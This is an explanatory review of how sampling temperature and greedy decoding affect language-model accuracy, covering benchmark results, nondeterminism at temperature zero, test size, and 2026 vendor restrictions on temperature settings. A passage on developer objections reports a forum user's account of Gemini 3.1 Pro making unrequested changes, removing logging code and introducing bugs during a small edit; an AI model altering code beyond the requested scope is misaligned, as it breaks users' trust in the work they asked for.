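Google's Gemini 3 models are among the few large proprietary models with a published temperature sweep that starts at zero. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested three of them on writing programs that build 3D objects, with three runs at each of five temperatures from 0 to 2. For Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, results at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1.0 were within one standard deviation of each other on every measure. The smaller Flash Lite did best at 0.7 and declined above 1.0. All three models did worst at 2.0.

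Greedy decoding also made the smaller models generate many more thinking tokens in this experiment. At T = 0, Flash Lite used about 63,000 thinking tokens per object when working from a text description, which cost $20.34 for all 212 objects.

One kind of agent did far better with sampling. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a model that searches a code repository and hands the relevant files to a coding agent. On 450 tasks it scored 0.110 for finding the right files with greedy decoding and 0.306 with a single sample at T = 0.9. The score depends on how often the model hands over any files and how good its lists are when it does:

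| Setting | Tasks with files handed over | Score when it hands over files | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.3% | 0.517 | 0.110 |
| T = 0.9 | 71.8% | 0.426 | 0.306 |

Greedy decoding usually produced no list, but the lists it did produce were better. On a separate set of 100 tasks, sampling tripled the number of handovers with almost no loss of quality. The result comes from a single specially trained model, so it mainly shows that a test should count missing answers separately from wrong ones.

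Greedy decoding tends to be more accurate on tasks that require exact output. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested whether nested expressions remain intact after conversion to text and back. Microsoft's Phi-4 succeeded on 35.7% of them at T = 0, 30.7% at T = 0.4 and 13.9% at T = 1, averaged over five runs at each temperature. Results varied by less than 1.5 percentage points between runs. Accuracy on expressions five levels deep fell from 34.6% at T = 0 to 12.7% at T = 1, while accuracy on those two levels deep stayed between 53% and 63% at every temperature. Deeper expressions need more correct tokens in a row, so there are more chances for an error.

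Coding agents produce even longer outputs, and one malformed command can end a run. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* tests Qwen3.5-9B on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software problems, with up to 500 steps each. Without truncation, the agent solved 46% at T = 1 and none at T = 1.5. With top-nσ sampling, it solved 52% at both temperatures.

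At T = 1, the difference between 46% and 52% is three problems, which is not statistically significant. In the same study's long writing tests, top-nσ left only one candidate token at a typical step, so the model mostly chose greedily. This is indirect evidence that mostly greedy decoding does not harm coding agents, although a few random steps may be enough to prevent loops.

### Factual questions

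For short factual answers, the choice of temperature seems to matter little below 1. The clearest evidence comes from MixEval, a test of about 4,000 questions with short, checkable answers, on which Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with a single sample at T = 1. Across the seven models, greedy accuracy ranged from 0.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher. On the medical questions in Renze and Guven's test, GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed with temperature (p = 0.993). In Roig's test on questions about documents, temperature zero won most comparisons, which also suggests a small advantage for low temperatures. MixEval and the medical questions require both recall and reasoning, so they do not measure recall alone.

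Looking up facts in the prompt becomes more sensitive to temperature as the prompt gets longer. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* tested this by hiding 16 labelled values in the text of novels and asking for each one. At T = 1, the truncation methods did about equally well at every length. At T = 1.5 and a length of one million tokens, top-nσ sampling retrieved 75% of the values, top-p 59% and sampling without truncation 48%. The entropy of the answer's first token rose from 0.02 nats in prompts of 8,000 tokens to 0.37 at one million. The model was less sure of the answer in longer prompts, so sampling sometimes picked wrong digits.

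### Why accuracy falls at high temperature

Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of containing an error the response cannot recover from. The chance that a response of n tokens avoids every such error is 0.999ⁿ, which is 82% for 200 tokens and 13.5% for 2,000.

Temperature can change the error rate very quickly, because the unlikely tokens are so numerous. Suppose that at every step one good token has a raw score of 20 and 50,000 bad tokens each have a score of 0. The softmax formula then gives these results:

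| Temperature | Chance of a bad token at each step | 500 tokens without one | 2,000 tokens without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.000002% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.010% | 95% | 81% |
| 1.1 | 0.063% | 73% | 28% |
| 1.2 | 0.29% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | practically 0% |

In this example, accuracy is almost flat up to T = 0.7 and then falls sharply, and longer responses fail at lower temperatures. La Rosa found the same pattern in a sweep of three models up to T = 2. Each model's accuracy collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, where responses were about half as long. The example assumes one good token and 50,000 equally bad ones, which isn't true of real models, so it explains the shape of the curve but not the temperature at which a given model fails.

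Truncation helps by removing the bad tokens, but it helps less if the software applies temperature first, because this flattens the distribution before top-p chooses its candidates. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, the typical number of candidates for top-p with p = 0.9 rose from 2 at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2.

The calculation also assumes every error is fatal, but a model can notice a mistake and fix it. If it fixes 90% of its errors, the fatal error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per token, and the share of 2,000-token responses with no fatal error rises from 13.5% to 82%. This is one reason a long chain of thought can remain accurate at T = 1. Grok-4.1's nearly constant results with reasoning on are consistent with this explanation, though they come from only 39 problems.

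Self-correction has limits, because a longer response also has more steps at which to make an error. In La Rosa's spot check on 25 MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy with thinking on fell from 56% at T = 0.7 to 46% at T = 1.3 (95% interval for the drop, 2 to 20 points). With thinking off, on 50 questions, it fell by 2.7 points. A model can also correct itself only while its text still makes sense, and once several bad tokens have made the context incoherent, it may keep producing incoherent text.

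### Different answers at temperature zero

In practice, greedy decoding often gives different responses to the same prompt, although it should give the same one every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

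Rounding can change a model's output even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. Worked from left to right, 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1 gives 0.1, but 10²⁰ + 0.1 − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects how the hardware splits up its sums. The token scores for a request can therefore vary slightly with how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can swap them, and every later token may then differ.

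Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant GPU routines so that they always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 responses were then identical. A test job took 42 seconds with the improved version, up from 26 seconds with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% with similar methods in SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

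These differences can change scores as well as wording. Ariel and colleagues reran 50 long greedy responses from Qwen3.5-122B with standard software. Only one was identical, and nine changed between correct and incorrect. The responses had already reached the token limit, so they were probably less stable than average. With the rewritten routines, all 50 reruns of Llama-3.1-70B matched exactly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, because a small rounding difference early in the response can lead to a different chain of thought. A single greedy run is therefore also subject to chance, so a fair comparison should repeat greedy runs too.

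### How large a test has to be

Most published differences between greedy decoding and moderate sampling are small, and many tests are too short to detect them. If a model has a probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a measured score is 9.1 points on a 30-question AIME exam, 7.1 points on 50 questions and 2.2 points on 500. The standard error of the difference between two separate runs is about 1.4 times as large, so showing a 2-point difference by comparing separate runs takes about 5,000 questions.

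Comparing the two methods question by question is more precise, because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the methods disagree on 40 of 500 questions and greedy decoding wins 24 of them, its lead is 8 questions, or 1.6 points. The standard error is √40 / 500, or about 1.3 points, which is less than half as large as for separate runs, but the lead could still easily be due to chance.

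Asking each question many times reduces the noise from random variation in the model's answers, but not the noise from having few questions. Even 150 responses per setting leave considerable uncertainty. In La Rosa's first run, Hermes-3's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 46.7% at T = 0.7 to 36.0% at T = 1. In a second run with the same 50 questions, accuracy was 42.7% at both temperatures.

Testing many temperatures and reporting the best one exaggerates the benefit. If four settings were equally good and their results independent, the best score would on average be about one standard error above the true accuracy, which is about 8 percentage points on a 39-question test. The exaggeration is smaller when all four settings use the same questions.

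Other choices can change scores more than temperature does:

- **Token budget.** Ariel and colleagues ran eight reasoning models on MATH-500. They averaged 85.5% with a limit of 30,720 tokens but 51.7% when the researchers cut the same responses off at 3,072.
- **Prompt.** The same researchers tried four wordings of a request for a bare answer on GSM8K. The average advantage over forced answers ranged from 6.8 to 17.8 points, because some wordings led models to reason first anyway.
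- **Software.** Llama-3.1-8B lost 30 points on GSM8K between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3 in one program and 43 points in another in La Rosa's tests.
- **Grading.** Salah and Muneer checked all 624 of their responses by hand, which raised accuracy from between 22% and 24% to between 29% and 32%.

Outsiders can't compare accuracy across temperatures for some of the most capable models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that 33 of the 205 models in its catalogue offer no temperature control, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

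### Results by type of task

The table compares settings for a single response. A range gives the lowest and highest difference among the models tested.

| Task | Better setting | Margin | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, models from 2022 to 2024 | No clear winner from T = 0 to 1 | Not significant | Moderate: nine models, but an insensitive test (Renze and Guven) |
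| Multiple-choice questions, small open models | Greedy over T = 0.7 | 2.8 points on average (−2.7 to 9.3) | Weak: 50 questions (La Rosa) |
| School mathematics | Greedy over T = 1 | 0.7 to 11.5 points | Strong against T = 1 (Song and colleagues), but little difference at T = 0.7 (La Rosa) |
| Olympiad mathematics, Grok-4.1 | No clear winner from T = 0 to 1 | Three problems of 39 at most | Very weak (Salah and Muneer) |
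| Mathematics, small reasoning model that loops | T = 0.6 over greedy | 11.6 points | Strong for this model (*Beyond Sharpening*) |
| Short programs | Greedy over T = 1 | 5.5 to 26.7 points | Strong, but only against sampling without truncation (Song and colleagues) |
| Code for 3D objects, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash | No clear winner from T = 0 to 1 | Within one standard deviation | Moderate: three runs per setting (*3DCodeBench*) |
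| Finding files in a code repository | T = 0.9 over greedy | Score of 0.31 against 0.11 | Strong for one specially trained model (*Scrouting*) |
| Exact structured output | Greedy over T = 0.4 and T = 1 | 5.0 and 21.8 points | Strong for one model (*The Communication Bottleneck*) |
| Short factual answers | Greedy over T = 1, barely | −0.2 to 2.1 points | Fairly strong that the difference is small (Song and colleagues) |
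| Questions about images | Greedy over six kinds of sampling | Ahead in 24 of 27 comparisons | Fairly strong for small models (Chen, Liu and colleagues) |
| Simple open-ended requests | T = 1 over greedy | Up to 2.4 points for six of seven models | Weak: a language model judged the responses (Song and colleagues) |

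## Temperature settings in released models

The comparisons above assume that users can choose the temperature, but many of the newest commercial models no longer allow this. Developers of reasoning models at first advised users not to lower the temperature. In 2026, Anthropic and Google stopped letting users change it on new models, and OpenAI does not support the setting while its GPT-6 models reason.

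### From advice to fixed settings

Qwen's *Quickstart* advises against greedy decoding for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in thinking mode because it can cause "performance degradation and endless repetitions". It recommends T = 0.6, top-p = 0.95 and top-k = 20 instead. With thinking off, it suggests T = 0.7 and top-p = 0.8 but doesn't warn against greedy decoding. Chen and Wang found that Qwen3-4B sometimes still loops at the recommended settings.

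Google released its first Gemini 3 model in November 2025. In its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, Google strongly recommended keeping the temperature at the default of 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. Google acknowledged that earlier models had often benefited from tuning the temperature, but it advised developers whose code set a low temperature for repeatable output to remove the setting. Google Cloud gave the same advice in its prompting guide.

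Anthropic restricted the settings in stages. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, accepted either a temperature or a top-p value but not both. Anthropic made a larger change with Claude Opus 4.7, launched on April 16, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its migration guide explains that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k on Opus 4.7 or a later Opus model returns a 400 error, the code for an invalid request. Anthropic applied the same rule to Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June. In its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic warns that the three settings can also cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume work released in October.

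Google (2026) deprecated the same three settings on July 21, 2026, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. For now Google ignores any values that users set for them in these models, but it plans to return an error in future model generations. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page gives the defaults as T = 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64. Requests that set a frequency or presence penalty to reduce repetition already fail.

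An API that ignores a temperature setting is probably riskier for users than one that rejects it. A program that sets the temperature to zero for Gemini 3.6 Flash runs normally, and its owner may believe the responses come from greedy decoding. A researcher could publish results labeled "temperature zero" that were sampled at the default temperature.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature, top-p and token-probability settings unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so users of those two models cannot set a temperature. Without token probabilities, users also lose one of the simplest ways to check a model's calibration.

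| Model | Year | What happens if a user asks for T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking mode | 2025 | It decodes greedily, against its developers' advice |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | It accepts the setting, against Google's advice |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models | 2026 | The request fails |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2026 | It ignores the setting and uses its defaults |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 | OpenAI does not support the setting |
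| GPT-6 Luna | 2026 | OpenAI supports the setting only with reasoning off |

### Reasons the companies give

Google's technical reason for its advice is that Gemini 3's reasoning capabilities are "optimized for the default setting" (Google). Google does not explain how it optimised them, and its guide contains no measurements at other temperatures. *3DCodeBench* found little sign of such problems at T = 0 for Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, but it did not test mathematics.

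Anthropic does not explain in its migration guide why it removed the settings. It recommends using prompts to guide the model's behaviour and adds that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. The second point is correct, because rounding can change a greedy response, but it only addresses users who wanted repeatability. Neither Google nor OpenAI gives a reason in the guides that announce the restrictions, so any fuller explanation is an inference.

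### Training on sampled responses

The likeliest technical reason is the way developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, the model samples several responses to a question and software scores each one. Training then makes the responses with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. The quantity it tries to maximise is the expected reward,

J = Σ p(y) × R(y), summed over every text y

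where p(y) is the probability of a text at the training temperature and R(y) is its score. This is the average score of sampled responses, much like single-sample accuracy. The greedy text is one term in the sum, and its weight is its probability. If a greedy response has 1,000 tokens with an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole text is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Training will practically never sample that exact text, so it never directly rewards or penalises it.

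A model can therefore score almost perfectly in training and still fail with greedy decoding. Suppose a model has solved a problem and can either check its work again, with probability 0.4, or present the answer in one of three ways, each with probability 0.2. After every check it faces the same choice with the same probabilities. The table shows how likely it is to present the answer within ten choices:

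| Temperature | Chance of checking again at each choice | Chance of answering within ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 3% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

If training samples at T = 1, nearly every response earns the full reward, so training does little to reduce the 40%. With greedy decoding, though, the model checks its work forever. A developer that saw this pattern would have good reason to recommend the training temperature or to allow no other.

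Training on samples does not guarantee good greedy responses, but greedy responses are not necessarily worse than sampled ones. The two share many of the same steps, so training usually improves both, and in *Beyond Sharpening* it greatly raised the greedy accuracy of a small mathematics model. Training that also penalises long responses would discourage the repeated checks in the example. The best temperature for users can also differ from the training temperature, so the argument explains why a developer might prefer some randomness, but not why the temperature should be exactly 1.0.

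### Watermarks

Fixed settings also help companies that watermark their text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a random number normally determines which of several similarly suitable words the model chooses. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead, so someone with the key can later check whether the choices fit the pattern. Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, and its method is a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

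The watermark needs more than one plausible next word. If two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the key can often select either one at T = 1. At T = 0.1 the first word has a probability of about 98%, and greedy decoding always picks it. Anthropic warns in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that text from six older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry the watermark at non-default settings.

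Watermarking may have contributed to Anthropic's restrictions, but Anthropic does not give it as a reason, and the dates are weak evidence for a link. Anthropic began rejecting non-default temperatures in April 2026, signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content in July, and had to mark the text of new models from August, a requirement that was foreseeable in April. Watermarking does not explain the advice that Qwen's developers and Google gave in 2025, which was about loops and performance.

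### Objections from developers

Some developers report better results at temperatures that the companies discourage. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a post on Google's developer forum, one user disputes the advice to keep T = 1.0 for coding. The user writes that when asked for a small edit at that setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unrequested changes, removed logging code and introduced bugs, and that the results were "far better" at T = 0.3.

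This is one person's impression, without a count of successes and failures at each setting. It is plausible, because a low temperature makes unusual edits rarer, and Phi-4 reproduced nested expressions more accurately at T = 0 than at higher temperatures. The unwanted edits also seem to have been a real problem, since Google advertises fewer of them as an improvement in Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google may therefore see them as a fault to fix in training. It stopped honouring the temperature setting in the same release, so the forum user's way of reducing the edits is no longer available on the newer model.

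Other complaints concern how suddenly the change came. On the day Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the model failed when accessed through Amazon's Bedrock service. Cursor was still sending a temperature, and Anthropic's software returned an error saying the setting "is deprecated for this model". In the thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor's staff called this a bug on their side and later fixed it, but another user's team had to switch to a different program to try the model. The developer who started *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* complained that the migration had more pitfalls than the announcement implied.

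The strongest objection to ignoring the temperature setting is probably about short answers without much reasoning. Suppose a model labels 1,000 documents and, for each one, gives one label a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the model is calibrated, greedy decoding is right on 90% of them and a single sample at T = 1 is right on 82%. Two sampled runs would also disagree on about 180 documents, while two greedy runs would disagree only because of rounding. Google recommends Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with minimal thinking for this kind of high-volume classification, but still ignores the temperature. OpenAI's rule addresses the objection better because it keeps the setting on models that can run with reasoning off.

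### What users can still change

For more repeatable output, Google suggests writing explicit rules for the task in the system instruction (Google). This can work well when the model samples with top-p at 0.95, the default for Gemini 3.6 Flash. If clearer rules raise the probability of the first label in the example from 0.9 to 0.96, top-p sampling drops the other label and every run gives the same answer. The rules help less when the model reasons first, because different chains of thought can still lead to different labels. Clear rules also make answers more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

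Instructions can also limit unwanted work. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic advises developers to state the scope of narrow tasks and to delete old instructions that tell the model to check its work, because it already does this and may overdo it. OpenAI offers sample prompts that limit how many tests GPT-6 Astra runs after a small code change. Developers can no longer write the opening words of a response on the newest Claude and Gemini models. As replacements, Anthropic and Google suggest system instructions or structured outputs, which hold the response to a given format.

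Reasoning effort is the main setting the companies now offer instead of temperature. It controls how much the model thinks and does not directly change how the software picks tokens, but it may matter more than temperature for accuracy on hard problems, as it did for Grok-4.1 on olympiad mathematics.

Anthropic warns that Opus 5 can overthink simple tasks at the highest effort level, and recommends a limit of at least 64,000 tokens at the top two levels so that the model has room to finish. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* advises users to test the levels again when they change models, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level. Users cannot turn off thinking in Opus 5.5.

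Users can also sample several responses and take a majority vote, which requires the responses to vary. Gemini 3 models return only one response per request, so the user has to send the question several times. Google charges $7.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a response of 10,000 tokens costs 7.5 cents and a vote over five costs 37.5 cents, plus the cost of the input.

Anyone who needs full control over the temperature can run an open-weight model. A sensible test would compare greedy decoding with the developer's recommended settings on the same questions, repeat both, and count unfinished responses separately from wrong ones. The results may not apply to a commercial model trained differently. Some older commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, still accept a temperature setting, but companies are withdrawing models of that age. Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5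 for retirement on November 30, 2026, and Google has limited Gemini 2.5 to existing users since September.
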